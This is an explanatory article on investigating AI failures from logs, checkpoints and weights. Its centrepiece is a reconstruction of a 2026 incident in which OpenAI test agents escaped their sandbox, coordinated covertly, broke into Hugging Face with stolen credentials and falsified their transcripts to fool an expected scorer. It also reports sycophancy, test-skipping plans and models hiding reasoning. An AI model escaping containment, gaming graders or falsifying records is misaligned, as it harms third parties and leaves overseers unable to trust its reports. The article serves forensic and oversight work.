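# Reconstructing when and why an AI system failed from logs, checkpoints and weights that may have been altered

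## What an investigator has to reconstruct, and how records go wrong

AI forensics is the investigation of an AI system after it has caused harm. Investigators try to establish what the system did, why it did it, and which part of the system or its supply chain was responsible. (The same phrase often refers to the use of AI in ordinary computer forensics.) The field is young, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, call its methods immature and its literature fragmented. They say an investigator should consider poisoned training data, a backdoor hidden in the model, malicious instructions planted in something the system reads, a corrupted document store, a swapped model and gradual drift. An investigator should also consider that there may have been no attack, and that the system produced a harmful output while working as built.

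These causes can look alike from the outside. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes two failures from the spring of 2025. On 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users excessively. The company suspected several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone, but could say only that they may have combined badly. In May, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The cause was an edit to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation. In both cases users saw a chatbot suddenly behave oddly, but OpenAI's fault was in the trained model and xAI's was in the system prompt, so an investigator would not have found the cause of Grok's behavior by searching its training history.

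### The records and who holds them

A **log** is a record of events that a system writes as it runs. The US standards agency NIST defines it slightly more broadly, as any record of events within an organisation's systems and networks. An AI service's log may include each request, the response, the time and the model version used, if the operator switched logging on.

Many AI systems now work as agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as a browser or a payment system. The log of one agent's run is a **transcript**. It contains the agent's instructions, the outside material it read, its tool calls and their results and, if the operator keeps it, the model's written reasoning. A transcript is good evidence of the order of events but weaker evidence of their cause. Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which an OpenAI agent's written reasoning contained a plan to cheat by skipping the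 tests it had to pass. They also cite the finding that penalising such reasoning in training can lead models to hide the behaviour, so innocent-looking reasoning proves little. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) points out that there is not yet a standard way to analyse logs.

The **weights** are the numbers that determine a trained model's behaviour. Anyone who has them can run the model again, on the input that led to the harm or on thousands of others. The result may differ from run to run, because text generation usually involves some randomness and because the output also depends on the settings, the system prompt and any documents that the system fetched. A **checkpoint** is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. An investigator who has a series of checkpoints can test each in turn to find the earliest one that shows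 the fault. The investigator still needs the service's own log, or the provider's word, to establish which version was answering customers on a given day, because neither weights nor checkpoints record this.

One party seldom holds all of these records. The developer has the weights, the checkpoints and the training data. The business that deploys the model has the prompts, the transcripts and the document store. A regulator or an injured customer starts with the outputs and whatever the others hand over. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical case in which a financial firm's assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm, working from its logs, reaches medium confidence. The regulator reaches only low confidence, partly because the provider updated the model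 before the regulator examined it.

The same paper points out that the exact text the system gave the model usually disappears with the request unless someone logged it. Weights and training data last far longer, but they stay with the developer. So the people a failure harms first are often the least able to get the evidence that would best explain it.

### Onset, first harm and notice

A failure has at least three dates. *Onset* is when the fault entered the system, *first harm* is when it first hurt someone, and *notice* is when a person first realised that something was wrong. These dates are easy to confuse. The most common mistake is to treat the date of the first complaint as the onset.

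In an invented example, an online marketplace uses an AI agent to decide refund requests. Buyers have 30 days from delivery to request a refund. A contractor fine-tunes the model (trains it briefly on new examples), but one file of examples wrongly applies a 90-day limit.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Records that fix the date | Holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March (onset) | The fine-tune puts the 90-day rule into the weights | Checkpoints from 11:00 and 15:00; training log | Contractor |
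| 9 March (first harm) | The agent refunds a purchase 74 days after delivery and charges the seller | Transcript; payment record | Marketplace; bank |
| 27 March (notice) | The seller complains | Email | Seller and marketplace |

To find when the fault began, the investigator asks both checkpoints to approve a return after 74 days, and repeats the request fifty times because the answers vary. The 11:00 checkpoint refuses every time and the 15:00 checkpoint approves 46 times. According to the training log, the file with the wrong limit loaded at 12:20, which narrows the onset to between 12:20 and 15:00. The marketplace put the new model into service on 5 March, so the fault existed for three days before it could harm anyone.

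The transcript of 9 March proves that the harm had begun by that date. To prove that it had not begun earlier, the investigator needs every refund decision since 5 March or the bank's full list of payments. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves a general version of this for claims such as "a person approves every external email". Given a complete log of approvals, one authenticated email that is missing from the log can refute that claim, but confirming it takes evidence that would have revealed any unapproved email.

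The onset also has the weakest evidence of the three. The bank and the seller keep records that the marketplace cannot edit, but everything known about 2 March comes from the contractor, who has the most to lose from it.

### Hashes, signatures and clocks

A **hash** is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, so anyone who has the file and its original hash can check for changes by recalculating the hash and comparing the two. This check is reliable only if the original hash has not been altered. Guttman, White and Walraven (2022), in *Digital Evidence Preservation*, NIST's guidance for people who handle evidence, advise storing it where nobody with access to the evidence can alter it. They prefer newer hashing methods to MD5 and SHA-1 because, with those older methods, a forger can prepare two versions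 of a file that have the same hash.

A **digital signature** ties a file to a signer. The signer computes it with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures* page, a valid signature assures the recipient that the claimed signer signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. It does not stop the signer from changing the file and signing it again.

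Signatures can also become less reliable as evidence over time. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and no effect on NIST's newer "post-quantum" standards. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that NIST already planned to discourage the older public-key methods, which include the most widely used signatures, after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that on 3 December NIST promised a faster timetable but gave no dates. Once someone breaks a signature method, forgeries made with it pass the check, so an old signature alone would no longer rule out a recent forgery. A hash that an outsider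 had held all along still could.

The times in a log come from the computer's own clock, which an administrator can reset. A *trusted timestamping* service uses a separate clock. It receives the hash of a file, adds the time and signs the two together. The signature proves that the file existed by then, but not when the events recorded in it took place, since someone could have written a false log five minutes before sending its hash.

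### Four ways a record misleads

**Someone altered the record later.** Suppose the contractor edits its training log so that the faulty file appears to load on 12 March, three days after the bad refund. If the marketplace had received a hash of the log on 3 March, the edited log would not match it. Hashes detect this kind of change well, but only if an outside party holds a copy of the hash. Guttman and colleagues list obvious ways to defeat a hash that is only stored internally, such as changing the evidence before anyone hashes it, or changing it, hashing it again and overwriting the stored hash. Linking each log entry to the hash of the previous one does not prevent this. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system with such a log, acknowledges that whoever controls both the log and its verifier can rewrite the entries and recompute every link.

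Careful reading is a poor substitute for checking a record against the outside hash. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made one change to a copy of each of 115 records of coding agents' runs, then asked AI models and people whether the records they read had been altered. The AI model that best distinguished altered copies from originals flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Human readers, deciding by majority in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals. The researchers had screened their changes to make them hard to spot, so clumsier tampering would presumably be easier to detect.

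**Someone deleted part of the record, or the software left part out.** Suppose the marketplace erases transcripts after 14 days to save space. The transcript of 9 March disappears on 23 March, four days before the complaint. The bank can still date the payment, but nothing shows why the agent approved it. If an outsider holds a count of the entries and the latest hash, investigators can detect a later deletion but cannot recover the deleted content.

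Checking hashes won't reveal an entry that the software never saved. Dai and colleagues found such omissions in ordinary use when they ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used *harness* (the program that runs a model, carries out its tool calls and writes the transcript). When the model sent several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. For this reason or a similar one, the transcripts of 19 out of 28 runs with GPT-5.5 lacked tool calls that the model had made, though all 19 looked complete. The researchers noticed only because their test environment kept a separate record of the messages between harness and model.

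**The record was never made.** If the contractor had saved only the final checkpoint, testing weights could not show when during training the problem began. The contents of working memory on the chips that run a model are lost within a request or shortly after, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun think recovering them is mostly unrealistic unless someone installed the means beforehand. Cryptography cannot help when no record exists. The investigator can only look for a trace that another party kept, and has to be careful about what a gap means. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an email with no surviving record of approval, after a storage migration lost the approval server's log for that hour. The approval may well have existed, so their verdict is "undecidable" and they count the lost log as a separate failing.

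**It was false when written.** The refund agent might write "delivery date checked, within policy" without having looked up the date. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which proposes a scheme for anchoring agents' records outside the company, states that a matching hash does not by itself prove that a record is true. Dai and colleagues tested this by setting aider, another harness, to falsify its transcript during the run while sealing the entries with a chain of hashes. It dropped the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in another 14, and the chain verified in all 28.

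People also write false records. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian and dragged her more than 20 feet while trying to pull over. The company's written report to the federal road safety regulator left out the dragging, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. On the same day, Cruise gave the regulator a video that showed the dragging, but it did not correct the account in a further report ten days after the crash. A hash of the report could not have exposed the omission, but the video could, because the car's cameras had recorded the event separately from the people who wrote the report.

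The same remedy works for agents. Dai and colleagues compared 84 unaltered records from runs with GPT-5.5, and 66 altered copies, with the outside ledger. They caught 64 of the alterations with no false alarms. But none of the sixteen agent frameworks whose code they audited kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

### Accident or intent, and whose

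A hash that no longer matches proves that the file changed, but not whether the cause was a failing disk or deliberate tampering. Some changes also leave the evidence inside a file intact. Guttman and colleagues recommend keeping several copies, so that an investigator can replace a damaged one, and hashing each file in blocks, so that only the blocks that changed are suspect. If only one copy exists, the investigator has to judge whether the change was deliberate from how the file was secured and from its **chain of custody**, the documented history of a piece of evidence. Under NIST's *chain of custody* definition, this history names each person who handled the evidence and gives the date, time and purpose of each transfer.

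If the change was deliberate, the investigator next has to work out who could have made it. A company under investigation usually controls the logs, the checkpoints, the stored hashes and the signing keys, so it can replace them all with a consistent false set that only evidence already held outside the company would contradict. An intruder usually controls less, and one who can write to the log but does not have the secret key cannot produce a keyed chain that verifies, which is why *BioFirewall* offers keyed chaining as an option. An AI agent that can write to the machine where its transcript is stored is in much the same position as an intruder, except that it also supplies much of the transcript's text as it works, so it can put false statements into the record without tampering with anything.

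## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Some of the agents also falsified parts of their own transcripts. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a small outside team have each published a reconstruction. Together they had far more evidence than investigators of an AI failure usually get, but some basic points are still unsettled.

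OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public, and the other was an unreleased research model that it had trained to be unusually persistent. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must exploit that flaw to retrieve a secret string, the flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sealed environment without internet access. Many of the tasks may be impossible. OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass. They discovered that they could use Artifactory, the internal store from which they fetched software packages, to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet.

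The outside team had two members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counts roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board and 700 in the attack. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next morning the agents got a Hugging Face server to disclose internal files, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands there. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, when it still did not know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and disclosed it publicly the next day.

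### Four starting dates

OpenAI's report contains at least four dates that a reader could take as the beginning.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence that Wijk and colleagues saw |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training tries to get internet access through Artifactory. It fails, but leaves a file there | None |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to Artifactory | One transcript |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through a rebuilt Artifactory and start a new message board | About 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main board |
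| 11 July | Agents get into Hugging Face's production servers | The same, plus published timelines for technical details |

A list of events at the end of the same report starts earlier, on 20 April, when agents first wrote a file to Artifactory.

The agents first got inside Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, the last date in the table, but they had already done harm elsewhere. They had caused an outage at OpenAI on 4 July, and on 9 July they had run commands in a sandbox that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. Agents in a different OpenAI workload had also misused Hugging Face earlier, on 26 May, when they used exposed Hugging Face tokens to create a repository there. OpenAI treats that as a separate matter.

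The onset depends on what the fault was. If it was the models' readiness to break out of their environment and recruit each other, the onset was during training, in May or earlier. OpenAI's findings support this. It trained the research model while agents had an earlier message board and internet access through Artifactory, and it found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels like these. If the fault was the weakness in Artifactory, the onset was when that weakness entered the software, and none of the four dates is right.

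The start date chosen for the account also affects how OpenAI looks. An account that starts on 8 July is mostly about agents exploiting a flaw that nobody knew of, and can omit warnings that an account starting in May would have to include. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

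OpenAI also limited the outside team to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It told the team that it chose the first date because a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory then, and the second because that was when the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. The team was not free to check whether 26 June was the first time. Nearly everything it read dated from 7 July or later. The one earlier transcript, which OpenAI supplied on request, shows an agent discovering a message board that other agents were already using. OpenAI assured the team that no critical steps were missing between that transcript and 6 July. The team's scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, so the only account of that is OpenAI's.

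### Dating actions from scattered clock readings

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for the actions in between. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those within the available time and computing budget. The investigators could see what each agent did and in what order, but not whether it acted before or after another agent, so they could not determine how an idea had spread across the message board or which agent had started the attack.

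Wijk and colleagues solved this by looking for moments when an agent happened to see a real clock. An agent might have asked its computer for the date, or received a reply from a web server with the current time in it. (Often this was possible only because the agent had internet access that OpenAI never meant it to have.) Between two such readings they assumed that every step took equally long. If the readings show times *t*₁ and *t*₂ and there are *n* steps between them, the estimated time of step *k* is:

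*t*₁ + (*k*/*n*) × (*t*₂ − *t*₁)

Suppose an agent reads a clock at 14:00 and again at 14:10, with 20 steps in between. The method assigns each step 30 seconds, so it dates the end of step 5 to 14:02:30. If the first step was a slow program that ran for eight minutes, and the other 19 steps split the remaining two minutes evenly, step 5 ended at about 14:08:25 and the estimate is about six minutes early. The error could not exceed ten minutes, because step 5 ended between the two readings. Errors of hours are possible only where readings are hours apart, or before the first reading and after the last. For steps outside the range of the readings, the team extended the trend from nearby readings if at least four of them showed a steady pace, and otherwise used the approximate start or end time.

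To test the method, the team hid one clock reading at a time, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the estimate with the actual reading. Over about 139,000 of these tests, the median error was 12 seconds. Nine in ten estimates were within about a minute and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The team acknowledges that these results make the method look somewhat better than it is. Clock readings come in clusters, so a hidden reading usually had another close to it, but an ordinary action may not. The test also left out the stretches at either end of a transcript, where the method is weakest.

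The team also ran a smaller check against times from outside the transcripts. It picked ten clock readings and ten actions that fell between readings, and asked OpenAI for the true times. The clock readings were accurate to within seconds, and the estimated times of the actions were accurate to within a few minutes. The check covered only twenty times, and the answers came from the company under investigation, but the team chose which times to check.

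Times accurate to within a few minutes are enough to establish the main sequence of events. For example, the team puts the first disclosure of Hugging Face's files at around 04:40 on 11 July, and OpenAI's own list has 04:38. This is only weak confirmation, because the team took some technical details of the attack from the two companies' timelines. Such times are less useful when several agents did the same thing at nearly the same time. At least three agents seem to have falsified a transcript entry shortly before the agent whose method then spread across the message board. They may well have done it first, but the team lists inaccurate timestamps as another possible explanation. One falsification even appeared to predate the board. The team suspects that the transcript was out of order, that the estimated time was far off, or that the event was not a falsification at all.

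The clock readings could in principle also be false, because they come from the transcripts and some agents were falsifying their transcripts. The team threw out readings that conflicted with the order of a transcript or with its start and end times. That would catch a wildly wrong time but not a plausible shift of a few minutes. Nothing suggests that any agent made such a change.

### How much the transcripts left out

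OpenAI selected the first transcripts itself. It provided about 80 and then some 200 more, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. To find out what was missing, the investigators drew 100 random messages from a second record, the message board, and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators found the authors of only three, and OpenAI found six after searching harder. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for authors that the search missed, the first 285 or so transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

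The team had already drafted two versions of its report when OpenAI invited it back for a third visit and supplied 1,196 transcripts, which partly overlapped with the earlier ones. This time the selection covered any ExploitGym run from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board. The team first learned on this visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying some entries. An earlier automated search for deception, run on the smaller set of transcripts, had not detected this.

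Once the team had about 1,300 transcripts, it sampled another 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them. It linked six more to an agent but could not find the action, in most cases because the transcript ended early or a reset had erased that part of the run. A reset returned an agent's working environment and memory to an earlier state. Two of the six messages came from one agent, whose later output expressed confusion about messages it had sent but did not remember.

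Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of it. The 90% figure looks about right, but "well over 95%" is slightly too strong if it rests on the sample alone, since one miss in 100 is compatible with a true miss rate of around 5%.

A more serious limitation is that the board served both to select the transcripts and to test them. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without touching the main board would be missing from the larger set, and the sampled messages would not reveal its absence. The earlier transcripts reduce this risk somewhat, because OpenAI selected them by other signs. Agents did communicate elsewhere, including in other parts of Artifactory, on an outside service and through datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at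 least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through Artifactory. The team's scans are consistent with that estimate and suggest that the channels outside Artifactory were minor, but the team did not examine the question closely.

### Entries that the agents falsified

The agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, so they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail them if they had obtained the flag by an unintended route. They put a great deal of effort into deceiving this scorer, but OpenAI did not run one, and they could have passed by submitting a flag they had worked out by other means. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain entries that misstate what the agent did or what result it got.

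All the cases the team found were small and obvious. The agents were trying out the method, and the team found none that had used it to hide a substantial action. But Wijk and colleagues do not claim to have found every case. A perfect falsification would leave an ordinary-looking transcript. The automated search behind the figure of 96 also missed several cases that the team found by other means, including one by the agent that had founded the main board. Gaps in the transcripts could contain others.

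The team argues against large-scale falsification. An agent had to make preparations before it could rewrite its history, and those preparations show up in its transcript. The agents also wrote quite openly about their plans. A search for attempts to disguise their written reasoning found none, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. If an agent had gone from harmless trials to successfully rewriting its history, the team would expect to see moderately ambitious attempts in between, and it saw none. The inference seems reasonable, but it depends on a search that is known to miss things.

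The agents also tried to delete or edit log entries. They could reach some log files inside their own environments, but the investigators read transcripts from a different logging system, which these edits did not affect. The team found no successful attempt up to 13 July.

OpenAI's account is hard to reconcile with these findings. The company acknowledges that models tried to tamper with their outputs and logs, but reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. Both statements could be true if OpenAI has another log that the agents could not influence. Someone could then compare that log with the transcripts and list every false entry, much as Dai and colleagues did with their outside ledger in the *Hearsay* experiments. Neither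 report describes such a comparison. The outside team did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of the team's assignment.

In the reasoning that the team read, the agents' goal was to fool the automated scorer, and they hardly ever mentioned human investigators. This helps in judging the models' intentions, but a false entry can still mislead an investigator, whoever the agent wrote it for.

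### What happened to the evidence

OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. By its own account, agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory on 13 July and again on 19 July. They may have been able to edit or delete messages before anyone made a copy. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that they changed much, because they had little reason to and the deletion attempts seen in the transcripts failed. But the team had no transcripts from 19 July, when agents also took over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and it does not rule out changes. A hash of the board lodged with an outsider on 13 July would have made it possible to check for later changes to the messages posted by then.

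OpenAI told the team that switching to a new installation of Artifactory on 6 July had erased the messages on the older message board. But according to its technical report, OpenAI had preserved the old installation's storage the day before, so messages from May and June may still exist, though the team saw none of them.

When OpenAI realised on 19 July that agents were loose in its systems, its priority was to stop them. It wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew they had compromised, began rebuilding the cluster, the database and the storage, and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. Any company with live intruders would do something similar, but wiping a machine destroys the evidence on it unless someone copies the disk first, and OpenAI's report does not mention copying these disks. OpenAI did preserve the files that agents had left in an account on an outside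 storage service, and these turned out to be important.

The weights survived, but Wijk and colleagues could not query the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down all work with the model's family and locked down the weights. It later moved the checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the keys that protect them. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that its own researchers had no access either.

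This is a sensible way to protect the weights from theft or alteration, but it also prevents the experiments that would best explain what happened. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board came from the 22% of tasks that no model has ever solved, which strongly suggests that impossible tasks drove agents to the board. To find out whether the attack would have happened without such tasks, someone would have to rerun the model on solvable tasks, and preferably also on impossible tasks with no message board available.

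The lockdown at first missed a checkpoint of the same family, which was still receiving a little traffic when OpenAI identified it and shut it down on 29 July. The company's own list of the relevant checkpoints had therefore been incomplete for nearly a week. An outside investigator who asks for every checkpoint can receive only the ones the company knows it has.

### A participant as analyst

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words), so three people could not read them in six days. They delegated most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using free credits from OpenAI that they value at about $400,000. Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, where it ran about 5% of the agents involved.

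Some of the resulting problems were ordinary mistakes. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One such agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a bland and misleading description. The analysis agent wrote this up without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, replied that the first might have overstated the concern, since other agents on the board had approved the change.

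Wijk and colleagues checked what they could by hand and did not catch Sol lying. They admit that they might not have noticed if it had lied, and that their impressions of the agents are probably too charitable. These problems affect their firmest numbers least, because when Sol links a message to a particular action, a person can look up the action and see whether the message is there. A summary of why hundreds of agents behaved as they did is much harder to check.

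For its own analysis, Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack code. So it ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own machines. The company points out that this kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials in-house. It also meant that neither of the models in the attack was interpreting Hugging Face's evidence, although nobody at Hugging Face could have known that at the time.

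### Hugging Face's separate record

Hugging Face published a detailed timeline in late July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a summary of it, which covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. While fighting off the intrusion, the company recovered most of the underlying logs from the Modal sandbox that the agents had been using as a base. It then matched them against logs from its own platform.

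The agents had full control of that sandbox, so they could have tampered with its logs. Matching the logs against Hugging Face's records helps, because an action that appears in both is hard to invent. Matching would still miss any action that the agents deleted from the sandbox logs and that left no trace at Hugging Face. It is also unclear why OpenAI dates the first code that agents ran in the sandbox to 08:30 on 9 July, six hours after the first action in Hugging Face's timeline. The two companies may have counted different things, since the sandbox logs also recorded submissions to an evaluation service.

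The records agree on the overall shape of the attack. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 7,677 actions on 11 July, about twice as many as on any other day. Traffic on OpenAI's message board peaked on the same date. One count comes largely from a sandbox at Modal and the other from a store inside OpenAI, so a shared error is unlikely.

The accounts differ more on motive. Hugging Face inferred that the intrusion was an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They had Sol classify 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. Sol labelled about 60 as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 as mainly interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The team did not have time to check these labels carefully, and most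 of the agents showed some interest in both. Hugging Face probably could not have determined the motive from its logs, because a command that downloads a private dataset looks the same whether the agent wants solutions or information about the scorer.

The two investigations came together almost by accident. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved from the outside storage account, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. According to Willison's account of a talk OpenAI gave, this was how the company learned of its own role, because Hugging Face had already cancelled credentials on the list after the attacker used them. OpenAI says two of the credentials matched. Hugging Face had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory and the name of the same storage account. The credentials alone would have been weaker evidence, because agents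 had found some Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, where another thief could have found them too. Each company had the matching details in its own records before it knew that the other was investigating the same event, so the link is about as well supported as anything in the case.

Later accounts are less independent. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's detailed timeline, so agreement between that timeline and OpenAI's report is weaker evidence than it seems. The disclosure of 16 July is better corroboration because it came before the two companies had made the connection. It described more than 17,000 logged events, the malicious dataset that let the attacker in, and the spread through several internal clusters over a weekend.

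### How independent was the outside team?

OpenAI set the dates, supplied the data and could redact any non-public information apart from the broad scope and terms of the engagement. It limited direct quotation from the agents' reasoning to thirty passages, so other passages appear only in paraphrase. Critics have argued that work done on these terms should not be called independent, since a company that dislikes the result can decline to invite anyone next time. Some want investigators with legal powers, like those who look into air crashes.

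Wijk and colleagues answer part of this in their report, where they state that they took no payment apart from the credits and that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text notes it. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and they knew their report might discourage other companies from giving outsiders access. They write that these concerns affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but that they stand by their substantive claims.

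Readers can allow for some softness of tone, and the counts are less open to that kind of pressure. The team also used the counts to push back. After its sampling showed how little the first transcripts covered, OpenAI provided more than four times as many. However frank the investigators were, though, they could not report on transcripts from May or from 19 July that they had never seen. OpenAI also engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings, and that work may have covered earlier dates. But CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers, and the technical report does not include its findings.

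## Two car crashes reconstructed from the makers' data

Critics who want investigators with legal powers can point to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates air crashes and some road crashes. In 2018 and 2019 it investigated how a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber, which built the driving system, gave the agency its logs, and investigators could check parts of them against other records. In April 2019 a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, killed a woman in Key Largo, Florida. Her family and her injured boyfriend spent years trying to get the most detailed record of the crash, which Tesla said it did not have.

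### The last seconds in Tempe

The Tempe car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system. Shortly before 10 pm on 18 March 2018 it was driving itself at about 45 mph, with an Uber employee, the operator, in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The system detected her by radar and then by lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The final report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), contains this sequence:

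| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of the woman | Predicted path | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object (lidar) | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between standing still and next lane | None |
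| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | System plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | System detects an emergency and withholds braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | System sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
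| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lanes. As a result, the software did not predict a collision until more than four seconds after the sensors first detected her.

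From that point on, the car behaved as Uber had designed it to. Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so the software withheld braking for one second if avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or increasing the braking faster than a set limit. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, although no alert told the operator to do so. After that second, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this would prevent the crash. Otherwise, it would slow gradually and sound an alert. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

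An outside observer cannot distinguish a car that fails to recognise a hazard from one that recognises it but holds back from braking. The log entry at 1.2 seconds before impact separates the two failures in this crash. The problem was perception and prediction until that entry, and afterwards it was a decision about braking that Uber's engineers had made in advance.

A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that the braking decision mattered a lot. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact 1.2 seconds before it hit her. It needed about 27 metres to stop when braking at 7 m/s², so under Uber's rule it did not brake hard. Tempe police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had reached full force at once. Brakes take a moment to build up, so the car might still have hit her, but far more slowly.

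Volvo's simulations support the same conclusion. The SUV came with Volvo's emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo stood to benefit from that result and assumed the sensors worked perfectly. But NTSB also cites a track test by Thatcham Research, in which a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

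The car was already slowing for a planned right turn at the next intersection before it detected the emergency. Investigators knew this only because the log contained the system's plans as well as the car's speeds. From the speeds alone, the slowing would have looked like a reaction to the woman.

### How the NTSB got the data and checked it

Uber gave the NTSB data for the whole trip, including the preparations in its garage and 39 minutes on public roads. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber provided a summary of the events before the crash and, at investigators' request, a playback of the sensor and motion data. Investigators built the timeline from the playback, so they depended on Uber to extract and present the data correctly.

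Uber was also a party to the investigation, as were Volvo and Arizona's transportation department. A party is an organisation that the NTSB brings in to help establish the facts. An NTSB investigator chaired the three-member group that examined the driving system. The other two members were the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division and a senior adviser from Volvo. The chief of staff also sat on the NTSB group that examined Uber's operations.

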